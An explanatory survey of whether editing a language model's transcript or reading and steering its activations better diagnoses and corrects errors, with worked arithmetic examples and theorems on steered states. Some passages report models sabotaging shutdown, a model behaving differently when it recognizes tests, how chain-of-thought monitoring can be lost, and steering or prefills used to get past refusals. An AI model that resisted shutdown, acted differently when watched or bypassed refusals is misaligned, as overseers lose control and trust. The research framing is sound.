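# Editing a language model's transcript or reading its internal states: which finds and fixes errors?

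## What a transcript shows and what a model computes unseen

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. When it answers a question wrongly, an investigator can look for the cause in the model's transcript or in its activations. The *transcript* is all the text the model works from, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies, the results of any tools it has called, and any reasoning it has written out before answering (its *chain of thought*). An investigator can change some of that text and run the model again to see whether the error goes away. The *activations* are the vectors of numbers the model computes internally to produce each piece of text. An investigator can read these for signs of a problem, or alter them while the model runs.

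A method can be good at finding what caused an error but useless for correcting the output, or the reverse. The way the text and the activations depend on each other helps explain why.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose standard design Zhang, Zhang and colleagues lay out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for working on model internals. The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or digits, and looks up a vector for each one. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, that vector has 2,560 numbers. A stack of layers (34 of them in this model) then updates the vectors. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step transforms what has collected at each position. Both steps add their result to the vector that is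 already there. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to a vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + feed-forward(*h*′)

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks either the most probable token ("greedy decoding") or a random draw, and appends it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

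During one pass through the layers, information can move up to later layers and forward to later positions. It can return from a late layer to an early one only through the chosen token, which re-enters at the bottom on the next pass, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out. This limits how much a model can compute between two written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit by the longest chain of elementary operations in which each has to wait for the one before. For the Gemma 3 family at full text length, the paper's upper bounds run from 4,490 operations in the smallest model to 11,662 in the largest. Although an operation can be as small as adding two numbers, these bounds leave plenty of room for unseen computation. Models that feed a hidden vector back in place of a token,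 or that pass hidden states from token to token, can do much more unseen.

Longer calculations have to go through the written text. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) erased the chain of thought of open reasoning models just before the models answered questions from two mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. So the written reasoning contains results that the model needs, though *Chain of Thought Monitorability* states that other relevant reasoning may not be written down.

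### Fixed by the text, but not readable in it

A model's weights are fixed after training, so its activations depend only on the text it processes. Anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute the activations.

The *key-value cache* stores intermediate results that a model could recompute, so it isn't a private memory, even though it grows with the conversation. When a model attends to earlier positions, it needs two vectors for each of them at every layer, a key and a value. The software caches these because computing them again for every new token would be slow. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, so the model can discard and recompute them. In tests on six models of up to 4 billion parameters, each model wrote the same 30 tokens under greedy decoding with the cache and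 without it. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, the keys also depend on a token's place within the window, but this adds only positional information, not extra content.

Two qualifications apply. The text fixes the probabilities of the next token, and if the software draws at random, the draw itself is still luck. Rounding also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one prompt can lead to different outputs on different graphics chips or with different batch sizes, even under greedy decoding, because tiny numerical differences tip a near-tie between two tokens. Computing in 32-bit precision removes most of the effect. (There is a theorem for the opposite direction too, that the activations identify the text.)

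The transcript determines the hidden computation, just as "37 × 48" determines 1,776, but a reader still has to work it out. For a language model, that takes billions of operations on unlabeled numbers.

A model's internal computation can differ from what it writes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude writes that it carried the 1, the method taught in school. Claude was also asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal step representing Texas, which was not named in the question. When they replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that an unwritten step affected the answer.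 However, Anthropic adds that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that people took a few hours to understand what it captured for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### The tools

A *transcript edit* changes, removes or inserts text and runs the model again from that point. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, for example, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rewrote models' earlier answers in a chat so that a chosen share were wrong. A *prefill* is text that someone else places in the model's own turn for the model to continue. A tester might begin the reply with "The capital of Australia is Sydney, so". *Resampling* runs the model many times from a chosen point to measure how often it reaches each outcome. For example, 17 of 20 reruns might reach the right answer.

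The other tools need access to the activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from them. Most probes multiply the activation vector by a learned matrix and turn the result into a probability for each possible label. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, and then asked which word went with one of the nouns. They used a probe to try to read the right word from the model's activations at the end of the question. The model may never use the information a probe finds, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

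*Steering* adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while the model runs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes this as changing the activation *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α the strength. Ravulapalli and colleagues used steering to push a model away from the word it was about to give and towards the word the probe had read.

*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with activations recorded in another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and copying some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activations are related to the landmark. If copying activations from a correct run into an incorrect one restores the right behaviour, those activations were sufficient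 for it in that setting. If copying activations from an incorrect run into a correct one breaks the behaviour, the activations they replaced were necessary.

Papers on error detectors usually report *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. In an easier version of the noun task, with four pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by whether the probe and the output disagreed, and got 0.813 to 0.951 across eight models. A high AUROC doesn't tell us how many of the flagged answers are wrong, because that depends on the threshold and on how common errors are.

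*Diagnosis* means finding where an error arose and what caused it, such as tracing a wrong invoice total to a mistyped price on line three. *Correction* means making the output right, in this run or in later ones. Typing the right total over the wrong one counts as correction, even if nobody looked at line three. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for often blurring diagnostic tools with tools for intervention. The two are easy to confuse because the same edit or vector can be used for both.

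### Three sources of error

Sometimes the context already contains a mistake when the model starts to write. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with the help of tools), describes how later steps reuse an early error, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, as if it were correct, so the result is internally consistent but wrong. Sinha and colleagues measured a related effect in models that kept a running sum, each turn adding the value of one word from a dictionary they were given. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in earlier turns, the less often a model updated the sum correctly at turn 100. An update counted as correct if it added the right value to the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got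 worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

When a model's mistake comes from a wrong line earlier in the transcript, an investigator can remove that line and see whether the mistake disappears. If it does, the edit has both identified the cause and corrected the error. A probe of the model's internal states might detect a problem as the model processes the line, but the line stays in the context until someone changes the text.

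An error can also arise during the pass that produces a token, even when the preceding text has no mistakes. Arithmetic provides the clearest examples. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had leading models of 2025 add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most errors came from misaligning the numbers or mishandling a carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10. Together, these two mistakes explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model that could run code to do the addition did much better, though it sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

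A transcript edit cannot directly change the computation within the pass where such a slip happens. It can replace the wrong token afterwards, so that the error does not spread, or it can change the earlier text, for example by asking the model to show its working so that each pass has less to compute. A probe could in principle detect that the next token is likely to be wrong before it appears. This would not explain the slip, but patching might then narrow down which parts of the model produce it.

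Finally, a model may write something else while its activations contain the right information, which Ravulapalli and colleagues call a legible failure. They tested the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure. On the questions those models got wrong, the probe found the right word about 32% of the time on average, against 12.5% for a random pick from the eight words on the list. When they kept the list the same and changed only which noun the question asked about, the word the probe found tended to change to match, so the probe was not just picking up the most recent word. The result is modest, since the probe missed the answer on most of the failures. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, and the averages do not show which individual failures were legible.

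In the transcript, a legible failure looks just like a miscalculation, since in both cases a wrong token follows correct text. An editor could restate the needed fact right before the question and hope that the model uses it, but the editor has to know which fact that is. A probe has a clearer advantage here, because it can distinguish a fact that is absent from one that is present but unused, and can supply a target for steering.

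### A worked example

Suppose a model has to multiply 37 by 48 and subtract 129. It writes "37 × 48 = 1,766" and then "1,766 − 129 = 1,637". The product should be 1,776, so the final answer is ten too low.

Small models make errors much like this one. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several of them 16,991 multiplication problems to answer without any working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. The tens digit was often wrong, and it usually differed from the correct digit by an even number, so a 5 or a 9 in place of the 7 would be more typical of Qwen3.5-2B than the 6 here. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern.

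Now someone who knows the correct product changes 1,766 to 1,776 and reruns the model from there. It should write "1,776 − 129 = 1,647". The answer has risen by ten, the same amount as the edit, which shows that the subtraction was correct and used the written product. If the model had still written 1,637, it would not have been using the written number. The edit has located the faulty step and fixed this answer, using a correct number that the editor supplied.

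Correcting a wrong product in a transcript does not show why it was wrong. By hand, 37 × 48 is 1,480 + 296, or 1,776. Carrying a 4 instead of a 5 while working out 37 × 8 turns the 296 into 286, which gives 1,766. Taking 37 × 40 to be 1,470 gives the same total. A model may also not use these steps at all, given how Claude adds 36 and 59. All these causes leave the same transcript, and the same edit corrects the product in each case.

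The edit also doesn't show whether the next product will be right. In the additions that Bie and colleagues studied, borderline carries failed largely independently, so if each goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If products fail in a similar way, which is a guess, correcting one does nothing for the next, except perhaps by removing a bad example from the context. Resampling from just before the product would help a little. If 1,776 comes up in eighteen runs out of twenty, the error was an unlucky draw, whereas 1,766 every time would mean a steady fault, but neither result would reveal the cause.

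Researchers could train a probe on thousands of other products to read the correct tens digit from the model's activations at the equals sign, just before the product. If the probe reads 7 and the model then writes 6, the right digit may have been available but unused. If it reads 6, or nothing clear, the model may have miscalculated, or it may hold the digit in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A model that writes one digit at a time may also not have computed the tens digit yet, since it writes that digit a few passes later. Even a clear 7 needs checking, because the activations also contain both factors and the probe may have learned to do some of the multiplying itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) examined this problem for addition but not for multiplication. To learn whether the 7 affected what the model wrote, researchers would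 have to strengthen it, by steering or patching, and see whether the product came out as 1,776.

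## Three views on where to look for an error

In the multiplication example, changing 1,766 to 1,776 fixed the answer but didn't show why the model had slipped. A probe might have given a clue about the cause, but no fix. Researchers disagree about where to look for such errors. Some work mainly on the transcript. Others argue that only the model's internals can show why it went wrong. A third group forms hypotheses from any available evidence, including internal readings, then tests them by changing something and running the model again.

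### Work on the text

Most methods for studying a model's internals examine a single pass through the layers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that this is too fine-grained for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens and uses each as input for the next. They prefer to analyze sentences, because a sentence often matches one step of reasoning, whereas a paragraph may combine several. On this view, finding the error in a long wrong solution means finding the sentence where the reasoning went wrong. This assumes that a model depends on the results it has written, so that a wrong one can mislead it. The sharp drop in accuracy that He and colleagues measured after erasing the chain of thought supports this assumption.

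Changing the text is also an experiment. The investigator alters one thing, runs the model many times with and without the alteration, and counts the outcomes, without having to interpret a vector. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) add that this works even when the written reasoning poorly describes the computation inside the model, because a sentence can still affect what the model does next. They resample because any one chain of thought is only one of many the model could have written, so the experiment needs repetition. Developers do something similar when they debug an agent by rewinding a failed run, changing a message and replaying the rest.

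Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) is an example of this approach. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown that would interrupt their work on a set of mathematics problems, which looked like a drive to survive. The DeepMind team read the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance rose from 84% to 100% over 1,000 runs. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance, though they did not rule out some preference for self-preservation.

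The edit corrected the behaviour, at least in that environment, but the diagnosis is more doubtful. A reader objected under the post that the model may have worked out that staying on would help it finish the task, and that the new instruction simply outweighed this reasoning. The team had also tried asking for the shutdown only after the task was done, and the models always complied. That result doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that a model with nothing left to do will comply.

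A practical argument for working with text is that it requires no access to the model's weights. Auditors have *black-box* access when they can only send a system inputs and see its outputs, and *white-box* access when they can also examine its weights and activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because such tests work on any kind of model and their results reflect how the system behaves in use. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. Editing a model's reasoning requires slightly more than ordinary chat access, because the investigator must be able to see the reasoning and insert text into the model's turn.

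The obvious weakness of relying on the transcript is that models leave things out of their written reasoning. To test for this, researchers often put a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out the hint makes the reasoning incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A model has to omit some information when it puts a computation spread across its whole network into prose. Many of the chains of thought that fail the hint test count as faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Macar and colleagues found that a hint can also gradually bias the written steps without ever appearing in them. If so, the text as a whole reflects the hint's influence even though no single sentence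 reveals it.

### Look inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued early on that auditors need to do more than query a model. They accept that querying is useful, but a model can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors therefore choose the inputs they think relevant and can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. With only query access, they also can't examine the system's components separately, so they may not be able to tell, for example, whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

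One of Casper and colleagues' objections applies directly to transcript edits. With black-box access, an investigator can trace a decision to something in the input only by changing the input and watching the output. They cite work in which explanations produced this way misled people or failed to identify the real causes. However, they wrote in January 2024, before reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give an editor many more places to intervene than a question and a short answer do.

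Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, take on written reasoning itself. They require three things of a faithful explanation:

- The steps must be sound.
- The answer must depend on them, so that reversing a step would change it.
- They must disclose the causes that mattered, though not every detail of the computation.

They collect cases in which written reasoning leaves out part of how the model reached its answer. In one, researchers reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned it. In another, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. Correcting the 16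 would probably not change the answer, because the model had already recovered from the error.

Barez and colleagues expect such gaps to persist because transformers compute with many components in parallel, while prose can follow only one line of thought at a time. A model may also have several routes to the same result. Asked for the square root of 144, it might both recall the answer and calculate it, so it could still answer 12 after someone deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. If deleting a step changes nothing, then, the model may not have used that step, or it may have reached the answer by another route. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about these mechanisms comes from small models. Redundancy also complicates internal methods, since the rest of a network can compensate for a part that researchers have disabled.

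Slips within a single pass, like the wrong digit in 1,766, leave only their result in the transcript. Internal signs of an error may also appear before visible ones. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to predict from the first step of a solution whether the final answer would be wrong. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text of that step. That classifier relied on word frequencies, so a capable reader might have done better.

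Casper and colleagues also want evidence that a failure will not happen, which is hard to get by querying a model. An auditor can show that a model panders to its users' politics by finding an example, but finding none proves little. They argue that there would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander if no classifier could predict from its activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. That evidence would still depend on which classifiers the auditor tried. If activations identify the text, as in the theorem mentioned earlier, the user's remark is always recoverable in principle, and a failed classifier shows only that it is hard to extract.

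Their last argument is that an auditor who finds a failure from outside can do little to repair it except suggest training on more examples like it, which may leave the underlying fault in place. Someone who traces the failure to particular components can target those components. A blog post, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases in which studying internals was useful, such as the discovery of attention components called induction heads, which led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. However, that discovery improved model design rather than repairing a particular error. The shutdown study also shows that outsiders have remedies besides training, since a clearer instruction was enough there.

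### Use both

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* both date from July 2025, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both, so their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the second paper, with about forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They propose having an automated monitor read a model's reasoning and flag signs that it intends to misbehave. In tests, models that exploit a flaw or sabotage a task have often described doing so in their reasoning.

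They give two reasons why this could work. On hard enough tasks, a model has to rely on the results it writes down. On easier tasks, it may still write out its reasoning from habit. The first reason is stronger, because a model can lose a habit, for instance if training rewards it for being brief. But some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

Developers could also lose this visibility through their own choices. If they reward a model only for right answers, its reasoning may drift from readable English. If they reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring text that is less faithful to how it reached its answer. Even judging only the final answers can influence the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights produce both. A model that reasons in vectors might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

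By October 2026 some of this worry had become concrete. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent leading models can do more without written reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. Training models explicitly to be monitorable helped in the paper's experiments, but nobody knows yet how well the gains survive further training. The paper also distinguishes three cases: the reasoning lacks the relevant information, it contains the information in a form others can't easily understand, or it is clear but the monitor misjudges it. A better monitor could help with the last two, but it can't recover missing information.

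For these reasons, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends monitoring only alongside other methods, preferably ones that fail in different circumstances. It suggests, for example, checking whether white-box methods also flag the words that a monitor treats as important. Barez and colleagues similarly would keep written reasoning for communication and check it by altering steps, training a second model to spot steps that did not matter, and patching activations.

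Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on model internals before adopting a mixed approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They now advise starting with the simplest method that might work, whether that means reading the reasoning, prompting, steering or probing. In one of their examples, the shutdown study, text was enough. In another, steering the model's internal activations was useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic researchers steered its activations away from that recognition, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

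*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains why a reading of a model's activations needs a test. Developers sometimes report from such readings that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, and a reading alone cannot establish that. Karvonen and colleagues would treat the claim as suggestive until someone changes the prompt or the activations and sees what happens. They admit that designing a change that isolates the suspected cause is often difficult.

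### Where the views part

Editing a transcript works only if text can produce the internal states that matter. Casper and colleagues think that some failures are easier to find by altering activations than by searching for inputs, partly because text comes in separate tokens while activations can vary smoothly. If steering can put a model into states that no text produces, text edits cannot reproduce everything that internal methods can do. But an error that arises only in such a state might never occur in ordinary use.

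It is also unclear when an edited transcript is a fair test. Barez and colleagues warn that a reworded step may be unlike anything in the model's training, so the model's reaction to it would reveal little about the original step. Macar and colleagues share the concern about text the model didn't write, and prefer replacements that it could plausibly have written. Even then, a model may restate a deleted idea a few lines later. Changing activations raises a similar question, because transplanted values may not fit the computation around them.

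The views also differ on whether detecting an error helps to repair it. Casper and colleagues expect a precise diagnosis to allow a precise fix. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal they found predicts errors but cannot be used to correct them. Transcript edits have a different limitation, since someone must know the right answer to write it in.

Finally, researchers disagree about whether internal readings explain more than the transcript does. Karvonen and colleagues found that AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The disagreement arises partly because Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts what the model will do when the input changes, whereas Barez and colleagues want it to reflect how the model reached its decision. A tool could describe the mechanism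 correctly without improving predictions if the transcript already contained enough clues. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that they could check every prediction by running the edit, while developers often use these tools when they have no such check.

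## Which internal states a change of text can produce

Under technical conditions, one theorem shows that different texts produce different internal states, and another shows that steering produces states that no text can. Neither theorem shows whether a change of text can produce the same *behaviour* as a change of activations.

### The activations identify the text

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that for any two different texts *s* and *s*′ up to a fixed length, a transformer's vectors at the last position differ with probability one. The probability is over the random weights from which training starts. The result holds even though attention averages over many positions and rescaling removes the length of a vector, which look as if they should lose information.

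The proof fixes two texts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)‖²

The texts collide wherever *h* is zero. Because a transformer consists of smooth operations, *h* is *real-analytic*, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two texts rules out the first case. If the texts differ in the last token, giving the two tokens different vectors and switching off the rest of the network separates them. If they differ earlier, setting an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position does so.

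Random starting weights then fall outside the collision set with probability one. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but flattens it almost nowhere.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution and finitely many training steps. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts. They found no collisions, and storing the weights of several models at 4 or 8 bits did not create any. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but in its tests the gap between the most similar internal states could shrink substantially with long contexts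 and coarse rounding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text from the activations. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded vector, then moves to the next position. For ten tokens and Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary of about 128,000, this takes at most 1.3 million tries, compared with about 10⁵¹ for testing every possible text. When gradients guided the search, SipIt tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token and recovered every test prompt exactly. It needs the vectors from every position in one layer. The final vector alone is enough in principle to identify the text, but the researchers give no efficient way to recover the text from it.

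So in an ordinary transformer, the text and the activations determine each other. They carry the same information, and a probe's only possible advantage is making some of it easier to extract. The theorem doesn't show that the model uses all this information. Correcting a comma thousands of words earlier must change the final vector slightly, but the change may be far too small to affect the next word.

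### Steered states that match no text

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask the reverse question: is there a text behind every steered state? They write the steered activation at position *i* as

*r̃*ᵢ = *F*(*r̃*₍<ᵢ₎, *s*ᵢ) + λ*v*

Here *F* is the model's usual computation up to the chosen layer, *s*ᵢ is the current token, *v* is the steering vector, and λ is its strength. The activations at earlier positions, *r̃*₍<ᵢ₎, are already steered, so the vector affects each position both directly and through those earlier activations.

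Almost surely, no text produces the same internal state as steering the model with a vector *v*. There are finitely many texts up to a model's maximum length, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a steered state would have to land exactly on one of them. This is only an intuition, because researchers usually compute *v* from the model's own activations, as the difference between the averages for two sets of prompts, and such a vector might line up with the natural states. Mishra and colleagues rule this out with the method of the earlier proof. They write the distance between a steered and a natural state as a function of the weights, and construct weights for which it isn't zero. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one position almost surely fails to match at the next.

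The experiments used three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, with ten prompts for each kind of steering. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. That failure adds little to the theorem, because the first position has only as many natural states as the vocabulary has tokens, so a shifted vector was unlikely to match one.

The natural states nearest to the steered ones usually came from the original prompt, and running the model on that prompt gave the unsteered reply. Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a question. With 32 or more, the Llama model began to behave similarly, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that the examples work through a different mechanism from steering, which may be right. But a long prefix changes activations for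 many reasons, and a plain distance includes all of those changes, even those irrelevant to the behaviour.

The theorem doesn't establish anything about behaviour. It applies to steering of any strength, including a vector too weak to change a single word of the output. By the first theorem, two ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer also have different internal states. So even if no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state, a prompt might still produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues state that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but their proof doesn't show this, and they leave near-matches to future work.

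They have better support for their warning that success with steering doesn't prove that a user could get the same result by prompting. They compared steering with a one-word prefill as ways to make models answer requests they would normally refuse. On five of seven models the two worked about equally well, and on a sixth the prefill worked 77% of the time and steering always did. On the seventh, which had been trained to resist altered activations, the prefill never worked but steering worked 91% of the time. The scoring only checked replies for common refusal phrases, so it may have counted some useless answers as successes. Even so, the seventh model shows that weakness to steering doesn't imply weakness to a particular text, though some other text might have worked.

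### How context and steering add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measure behaviour directly. They asked models whether they would say statements typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one, and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted it. They varied both the number of earlier examples in the context, from 0 to 128, and the strength of a steering vector for that personality. The two effects add up in the *log odds*, the logarithm of the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence:

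log odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ

*N* is the number of examples and *m* is the steering strength. The constant *b* is the model's starting tendency, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is how much the examples add, and α is how quickly their effect diminishes. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence that the personality applies, and steering as a change in the probability the model assigns to the personality before any examples.

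Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* = −4, *a* = 2, γ = 1 and α = ½. Without steering or examples, the log odds are −4, a probability of about 2%. Four examples add √4 = 2 to the log odds, and one unit of steering also adds 2.

| | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Steering, *m* = 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Either change alone raises the probability by 10 percentage points, but together they raise it by 48. Steering also cuts the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 50% from 16 to 4. A small text edit may therefore have a large effect only because the model was already near its tipping point.

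The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities measured in Llama 3.1 8B at steering strengths not used to fit its constants, and equally well in a 70-billion-parameter version. The formula describes averages over many contexts, not single conversations. It breaks down under strong steering, when the answers drift towards 50/50. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

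Mishra and colleagues object to treating the two methods as equivalent because no set of examples reproduces a steered state. Both results can be true, because the log odds are a single number while an activation vector contains thousands, so many different states can give the same odds for one answer. Two interventions that produce the same odds on a yes-or-no question may therefore differ in their other effects on the model.

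The layers after the intervention may also bring different states closer together. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared activations from real text with artificial vectors that had the same averages and correlations. The real activations tended to grow moderately in length from layer to layer, while the artificial vectors often shrank. After further layers the artificial vectors began to grow like the real activations, which suggests that the model pulls unusual states back towards familiar regions, or *basins*. Steering would then work by pushing a state from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B, pushing the state at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. The length measurements show only that artificial vectors come to grow like real activations, so a steered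 state may still differ from any state that text produces.

### A prompt as a change of activations

An instruction in a prompt also changes activations, and researchers can measure that change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, first let a model write a reply *y* to a prompt *x*′ that contained an instruction, for example to flatter the user. They then ran the same reply through the model after the original prompt *x*, which lacked it, and subtracted:

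Δᵢ = *A*ᵢ(*y* after *x*′) − *A*ᵢ(*y* after *x*)

Δᵢ is what the instruction adds to the activations at position *i* of the reply. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas standard steering adds the same vector everywhere. Adding exactly Δᵢ at each position would produce a natural state by construction, so the theorem about steered states covers only a fixed vector added throughout.

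Heyman and Vandeputte trained a simple imitation of Δᵢ that keeps a single direction but computes a separate strength for each token from its activations. When they applied it at every layer of a small Llama model, the activations came close to the ones the flattery prompt produced. From the tenth layer on, they were closer than the activations produced by differently worded prompts asking for the same thing. This is some evidence on near-matches, which Mishra and colleagues left open, though only for steering trained to imitate a prompt. Ordinary steering in one layer took the model further from the prompted state than no steering did, but the gap narrowed in later layers, much as Finlayson and colleagues would predict.

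A single steering direction isn't enough for every instruction. On a test of format instructions, Gemma 2 9B complied 86% of the time when the prompt contained the instruction. Without the written instruction, it complied 13% of the time with fixed steering in one layer, hardly more than with no steering, and 66% of the time when the steering strength was set separately for each token. For several types of instruction, training the steering barely brought the activations closer to those produced by the written instruction.

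### What each kind of change can reach

In the multiplication example, changing 1,766 to 1,776 gives the model the same activations, apart from rounding error, as if it had written 1,776 itself. A transcript edit always leads to a state that some text produces, although the model might never have written that text. An edit also changes the activations at every later position, at least slightly, so an investigator can't use it to alter one internal quantity and hold the others fixed.

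Steering can be much more local than a change of text. It can act in one layer, at one token and along one direction, and leave everything before that point untouched. An investigator could strengthen the model's representation of the digit 7 just before it writes the product, without putting the product into the text. The resulting state may never occur in a conversation, in which case it is unclear what we can infer about ordinary use from the model's reaction. This doubt applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour when steering suppressed its recognition of tests. The model might act that way when it believes a situation is real, or the misbehaviour might partly be an effect of the unusual state.

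The size of a change to a model's internal state matters more than whether a change of text could produce exactly the same state. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models strong steering as reducing a model's ability by moving its activations away from the region they normally occupy. The path that the activations follow also matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line led to outputs far from the model's usual ones, while steering along a path fitted to its natural activations gave more natural results. Finding out whether steering can repair errors requires experiments that score the corrected answers.

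### Models that reason in vectors

All this assumes that a model passes its intermediate results on as words. Some experimental models don't. In Coconut and CODI, two designs that Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, examine, the model takes the vector *h*ₜ from its last layer and feeds it back as the next input, without choosing a token:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ)

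The function *g* either leaves the vector as it is or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of such steps, the model goes back to writing words. A model of this kind might work out 37 × 48 − 129 and write only "1,637", so the transcript would have no line containing 1,766 to correct.

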